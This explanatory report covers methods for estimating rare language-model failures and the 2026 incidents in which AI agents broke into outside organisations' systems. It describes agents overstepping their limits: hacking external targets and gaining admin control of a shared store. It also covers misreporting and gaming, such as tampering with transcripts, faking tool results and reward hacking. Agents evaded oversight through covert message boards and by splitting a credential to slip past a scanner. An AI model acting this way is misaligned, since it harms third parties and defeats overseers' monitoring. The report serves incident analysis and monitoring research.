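In one experiment, researchers had a tiny model finish a children's story and estimated how often the result was toxic. About a million direct samples gave a rate of 1.24 in 100,000. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, one of the best versions of the new method averaged 1.25 in 100,000, while Angell and colleagues' method averaged 1.67. This comparison makes the new method look better than the evidence justifies, because a million samples would contain only about 13 toxic stories. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000, a range that includes both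 averages.

The standard deviation between runs was about 2.1 in 100,000 for the new method and 3.7 for Angell and colleagues' method. Direct sampling with the same number of stories would give about 2.9. On this prompt, the new method was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, while Angell and colleagues' importance sampling was worse than direct sampling. This shows that altering a model doesn't always save work, though one prompt on a tiny model doesn't overturn Angell and colleagues' own results. When Liu and co-authors grouped the openings at random, 91% of runs returned zero, even though the estimates were still right on average.

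They also tested harmful requests on Llama 3.1 8B, where the new method came closer to the reference rates than importance sampling did in all three categories reported in the main comparison. But the model failed 2.6% of the time in one of these categories and 3.8% in another. A direct sample of the same size, 1,024 answers, would contain about 27 failures in the first and 39 in the second, so neither category needs a special method.

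### Searching for prompts that cause a failure

Transluce searches for prompts that bring out rare behaviours instead of waiting for them to turn up in a sample. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues trained investigator models to write prompts that elicit a specified behaviour from another model. If the behaviour is very rare, almost every prompt fails and the investigator has nothing to learn from. A Transluce researcher explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that the group now samples from a separate model, much as in importance sampling, to reward an investigator for getting closer to the behaviour.

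Transluce's propensity bound is a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses match a written description, according to the summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, which says Transluce has used the method on open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a review finds no failures, while the propensity bound gives a minimum rate for the prompts in question. A propensity bound near zero therefore doesn't show that the true rate is low.

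The investigators' prompts are supposed to be realistic, but they are chosen because they provoke failures. The results can show that a failure exists and how to provoke it, but not how often users would run into it. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare to ever matter, and can miss real ones by looking in the wrong place.

| Work | What varies at random | What it estimates | Models tested |
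|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Answers to one prompt | Chance of a harmful answer | Five open models |
| Jones and colleagues | Prompts from one source | Risk from the worst prompt in a larger set | Claude models |
| Parulekar and Liu | Strings of random tokens | Chance of one chosen next token | Models with one to four layers |
| Liu and colleagues | Answers to one prompt | Chance of a harmful answer | A tiny story model, Llama and Qwen |
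| Transluce | Answers to prompts written by an investigator | Lower bound on a behaviour | Open models, including Llama and Qwen |

Most of these methods need the model's weights or activations, so outside auditors can't use them on a commercial model without the developer's help. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues are an exception because an auditor can estimate elicitation probabilities by sampling answers through an API, though this takes many more samples.

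### When the estimates are wrong

Someone has to identify a failure before any of these methods can estimate its probability. For example, no one could have estimated the probability of calculator hacking before realising that a model might do it. Altering a model also requires examples of the behaviour, or at least a good idea of what suppresses it.

Liu and colleagues' method gives more accurate estimates when the definition of a failure changes later. They first estimated the rate of highly toxic stories, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. At the lowest threshold, direct sampling gave a rate of 2.89 in 10,000. Versions of their method gave estimates between 2.85 and 3.30, while reused samples from the altered model gave 1.21 because that model had concentrated on the most toxic stories. A developer who revises a grader's criteria could therefore regrade the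 stored answers, but would still have to think of the new criteria.

Importance sampling estimates how often the grader would flag the original model's answers, whether or not the flags are right, so false alarms still count toward the estimate. Reviewers should check the flagged answers with the largest weights first, since one false alarm among them can outweigh dozens of correct flags.

The forecasts also assume that future prompts will resemble the tested ones. Jones and co-authors took both sets of prompts from the same source and did not test what happens when the two differ. They suggest building tests from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as real prompts arrive. Later prompts can still differ from the tested ones, because users change their requests when a model improves and attackers try something else when an attempt fails.

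Even without any such change, the straight line works only if the worst prompts are risky for the same reasons as the others, only more so. A backdoor breaks this assumption. Suppose a model always misbehaves when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and one prompt in a million contains it. A test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly include none with the phrase, so the phrase would have no effect on the ten highest scores. The forecast could be accurate for ordinary failures and still miss the worst prompt.

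Importance sampling has a similar weakness if the altered model doesn't fail in the same ways as the original. Suppose the original model fails in two ways, each with probability 1 in 20,000, and the alteration makes only one of them more common. In about 97% of runs with 500 answers, the second kind of failure won't appear and the estimate will be about half the true figure. In the other runs, it will appear with a weight of about 1 and the estimate will be at least 20 times too high. The average over many runs would be correct, but a developer who does one run will probably get a figure that is too low, with no sign that anything is missing. Repeating the estimate with models altered in different ways might expose the problem, because the results should agree if each model covers all the important failures.

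Long tasks make the weights harder to control. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't write out reasoning first. To extend the method to conversations, they suggest multiplying the weights from each turn and using another model to play the user. If each turn's weight can be anywhere between ½ and 2, the combined weight after ten turns can be anywhere between about 1/1,000 and 1,000, and a few transcripts could determine the estimate. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls would have far more than ten steps.

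## What review showed before and after the AI agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic had transcripts of their agents' work, and both have published accounts that help show whether anyone had noticed the pattern beforehand and how long discovery took.

### Four cases

| Case | When it happened | When the developer found out | How it came to light | Earlier signs |
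|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | The victim detected it | Agents leaving each other notes from May; alerts on 27 June and 5 July |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | OpenAI searched old transcripts | The portal repeatedly blocked the agent |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | Anthropic searched old transcripts | Models wrote that their targets might be real |
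| Google's Gemini at three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was itself the one to discover the July attack. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* reports that Hugging Face's own AI was integral to detecting and investigating the breach. On 16 July, when the company announced the attack, it didn't know which language model was behind it.

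OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, and staff traced it to a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. On 20 July, they told Hugging Face about stolen credentials they had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same attack.

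The Medicare case took longer to find. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages released in November. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after that.

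The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI to review its training incidents, and that this review uncovered the Australian cases. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company should have informed those affected much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

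Anthropic began reviewing its test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI (2026) disclosed the Hugging Face attack. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Reviewers found suspicious transcripts on the first day and had identified all three incidents by the end of the second. The earliest incident dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

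The Ukrainian site bzh.life mentions the Google case in *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article about the Medicare breach. It calls Gemini's break-ins the first known case of an AI leaving a controlled test and entering real systems, although Anthropic's earliest incidents happened a month earlier. The article doesn't explain how the break-ins were discovered, so the case is not evidence for or against reviewing transcripts.

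At Anthropic, almost all of the delay came before anyone started looking. The reviewers could search quickly because they knew from OpenAI's disclosure to look for models reaching the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. Before that disclosure, they would have had to discover the pattern themselves.

Reading a random sample would probably not have revealed it. Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved, so a reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of them. Anthropic gives no recall figure for its search, which may have missed other cases.

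The transcripts contained clear signs that a grader could have found. In all four runs against one organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Only the third model, an internal research version, stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic accepts that monitoring the logs as the tests ran would have helped expose the problem sooner.

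### What OpenAI had seen by July

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the pattern well before the attack on Hugging Face. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in a software store that many agents shared: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into an unauthorised message board. By 26 May, agents were also using the store to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and also noticed some cases of forbidden internet access.

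On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had made the store unavailable, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took the store offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

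OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as missing and failing to act on several warnings. The failure to act seems more important, because OpenAI's tools and staff had detected the behaviour at least twice by the end of June. A grader with higher recall might not have changed the outcome unless someone had also passed the finding on.

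*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two of the earlier, milder failures OpenAI saw when its staff used a model built to work alone for long periods. In one, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and posted the results publicly on GitHub. In the other, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, so the model split the credential into two pieces that the scanner wouldn't recognise.

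OpenAI's tests before internal release had not caught these behaviours. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole transcript instead of judging single actions. It then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI gives no counts, so the improvement is hard to assess.

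OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. It reported no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access to the model several weeks earlier. This may well be accurate, but it covers only one model in monitored use by staff. OpenAI had mostly monitored written reasoning in such use, particularly coding, rather than in research tests like ExploitGym.

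Records of ordinary customer use would probably have shown even less. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's commercial products. If a model attacked such systems in 1% of test runs, it could do so in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs of the same tasks in the commercial setting.

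### What OpenAI found when it looked back

After the attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of old transcripts from training and testing. It found that cheating had increased during the training runs that contributed to the main model involved. In one of those runs, the model also probed systems outside its task more and more often. Training had sometimes rewarded this. For example, one agent had to set the time on a social media post, but its interface had no way to do so. It gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received a positive score.

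The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant during the training run that OpenAI examined, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, became much more common. A team would have needed to grade the severity of these messages, as well as track their prevalence, to detect that increase.

The review also identified conditions that made the failure more likely. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to use the board. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, so OpenAI could have read more transcripts from the unsolved tasks before the attack, which would have been a much better way to find the behaviour than sampling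 every task equally.

### METR's review of the Hugging Face records

OpenAI let outside researchers examine the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

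The researchers received a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries, mostly file fragments, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long and many of them millions of tokens long. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of those joined the attack.

OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts selected this way can show how agents carried out the attack, but they are poor evidence of how many agents stayed out of it. After METR pointed out the limits of this data, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for use of the main message board, and METR substantially revised its report as a result.

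To check how much was still missing, the researchers picked 100 random messages and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board, but only a little over 90% of the activity itself, because many transcripts had gaps. This is good evidence that the collection was nearly complete for the main board, though agents also communicated elsewhere.

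Three people couldn't read this much material in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of computing credits. The model wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were also hard to check. It overlooked a large amount of data when preparing one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent's proposed change to Hugging Face's code was malicious and deceptive.

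GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. METR found no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but could not rule this out. Repeating part of the work with a different developer's model would have been a useful check, although both models might still have made some of the same mistakes.

Some estimates also depended heavily on how reviewers defined the behavior. A classifier found that at least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that included some other ways of interfering with scoring. Readers need to know which definition the reviewers used to compare either figure with one from another incident.

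Tampering is a particular problem because it alters the evidence. METR found that at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked tool results, and its classifier had missed at least one other case. All the fakes it saw were small, obvious tests aimed at the automatic scorer, not human investigators. Better fakes would have been harder to detect.

OpenAI's account of the tampering seems to conflict with METR's. OpenAI writes that no tampering attempt it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors, while METR writes that agents altered outputs in the transcripts it received. The companies' graders may use different records from those METR read, but neither account explains the difference.

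The two organisations also describe the agents' motives differently. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, because many already believed their tasks were impossible. In future searches, a grader told to look only for stolen answers could miss an agent that breaks into a system to learn how its work will be marked.

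METR could not determine why many agents stopped at the same time on 12 July. It also could not rule out that agents had deleted messages or edited their transcripts. It had no access to the main model, so it could not rerun the agents under other conditions.

OpenAI also set the scope and could remove non-public information from the published report. Fortune (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. METR says the period officially began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and how the behaviour arose in training, so METR's review can't settle whether OpenAI should have acted on the signs from May.

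### Warnings from testing

The general pattern was public before the attack. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had documented dozens of incidents across all major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR also cites an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute as evidence that other companies' agents had set up improvised message boards. These findings gave developers good reason to search their records, but did not predict which company's agents would attack which target.

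In September, the UK institute gave a more specific warning, based on a simulation. An early version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, attacked targets outside its task without being asked in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. These rates come from a situation built for the test and don't measure how often the models would do this in ordinary use.

The result is still useful because OpenAI's replay of its staff's coding tasks had suggested the opposite, with Astra receiving about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results could be correct if Astra is safer in everyday coding but more likely to overstep when a hacking task gives it the opportunity. A developer that ran only one of the two tests would get a misleading impression of which model was safer.

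Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is the clearest case of a review affecting a decision before customers had the model. However, nobody can know whether the review prevented an incident, because the release might not have caused one.

### Judging the signs in hindsight

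In May, the note asking for a missing file was one odd event among an enormous number of training runs. It looks like an obvious precursor once investigators know that agents used a message board to attack another company. An outsider would need to know how many similar alerts OpenAI's tools had raised, and how many had turned out to be harmless, to judge whether staff should have stopped the test on 27 June. OpenAI doesn't give these figures.

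If there had been 200 comparable alerts in three months, and two of them had each come before a serious incident, a responder who allowed every test to continue would have been right 99% of the time. Stopping every test would have prevented both incidents but interrupted 198 tests unnecessarily. Those interruptions might be justified to avoid an attack on another company, but we can't judge that from the two successful warnings alone.

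Some of what OpenAI missed was recognizable without hindsight. Responders had identified the message board by 27 June, and on 5 July they found administrator-level access to a system the agents could reach. The two findings were related, the second was more serious, and both came within nine days. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The company also claims that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying the same attack. A fairer test would use several months of ordinary runs and incidents that weren't used to design the monitoring, and would count false alarms as well as detections.

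False alarms matter more under OpenAI's new procedure because staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI's first safeguards for its long-running model were deliberately conservative, and the company has since adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Even a monitor with high recall may do little good if staff become used to dismissing its alerts.

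### What reaches the public

The table omits an incident that became public through the press. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the takeover for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. If the employees' account is right, the delay was in telling the public, since people inside the company already knew.

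PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* describes a Reuters report that six groups of outside investigators later identified more than ten other websites where OpenAI's agents had communicated without permission, including old wikis and text-storage sites. The agents' behaviour on these sites did not amount to hacking. The messages were on the open web, so the investigators didn't need OpenAI's transcripts to find them.

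OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment found during training, testing and use. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data going back to November 2025, so more cases may emerge from a period it had previously treated as uneventful.

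Public databases collect such incidents so that researchers can compare them. The AI Incident Database lists the Medicare breach as incident 1707 and links six reports about it. The entry uses the date the breach occurred, 18 June. That suits a history of events, but readers could easily assume that people knew about the breach in June.

The OECD runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news sources. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September, although Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July and the earliest happened in April. Researchers who used the monitor's dates to measure trends would place these incidents up to five months late.

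The monitor's entries also vary greatly in severity. OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026) describes a fault that lasted about four hours and caused only inconvenience. A simple count gives it the same weight as the entry on break-ins at three organisations. Both entries have AI-generated summaries, so the original disclosures are a better source for exact details.

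Incident databases are useful for discovering failure patterns. A reviewer could take a description of an incident at one company and search another company's transcripts for similar behaviour, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's announcement. The databases are much less useful for estimating prevalence, because they don't record how many runs passed without an incident and can't include cases that nobody has found or disclosed. Companies that search thoroughly and publish what they find will also have more entries than those that don't. A rise in entries after July 2026 could mean that agents had become more dangerous or that developers had started reading their old transcripts.
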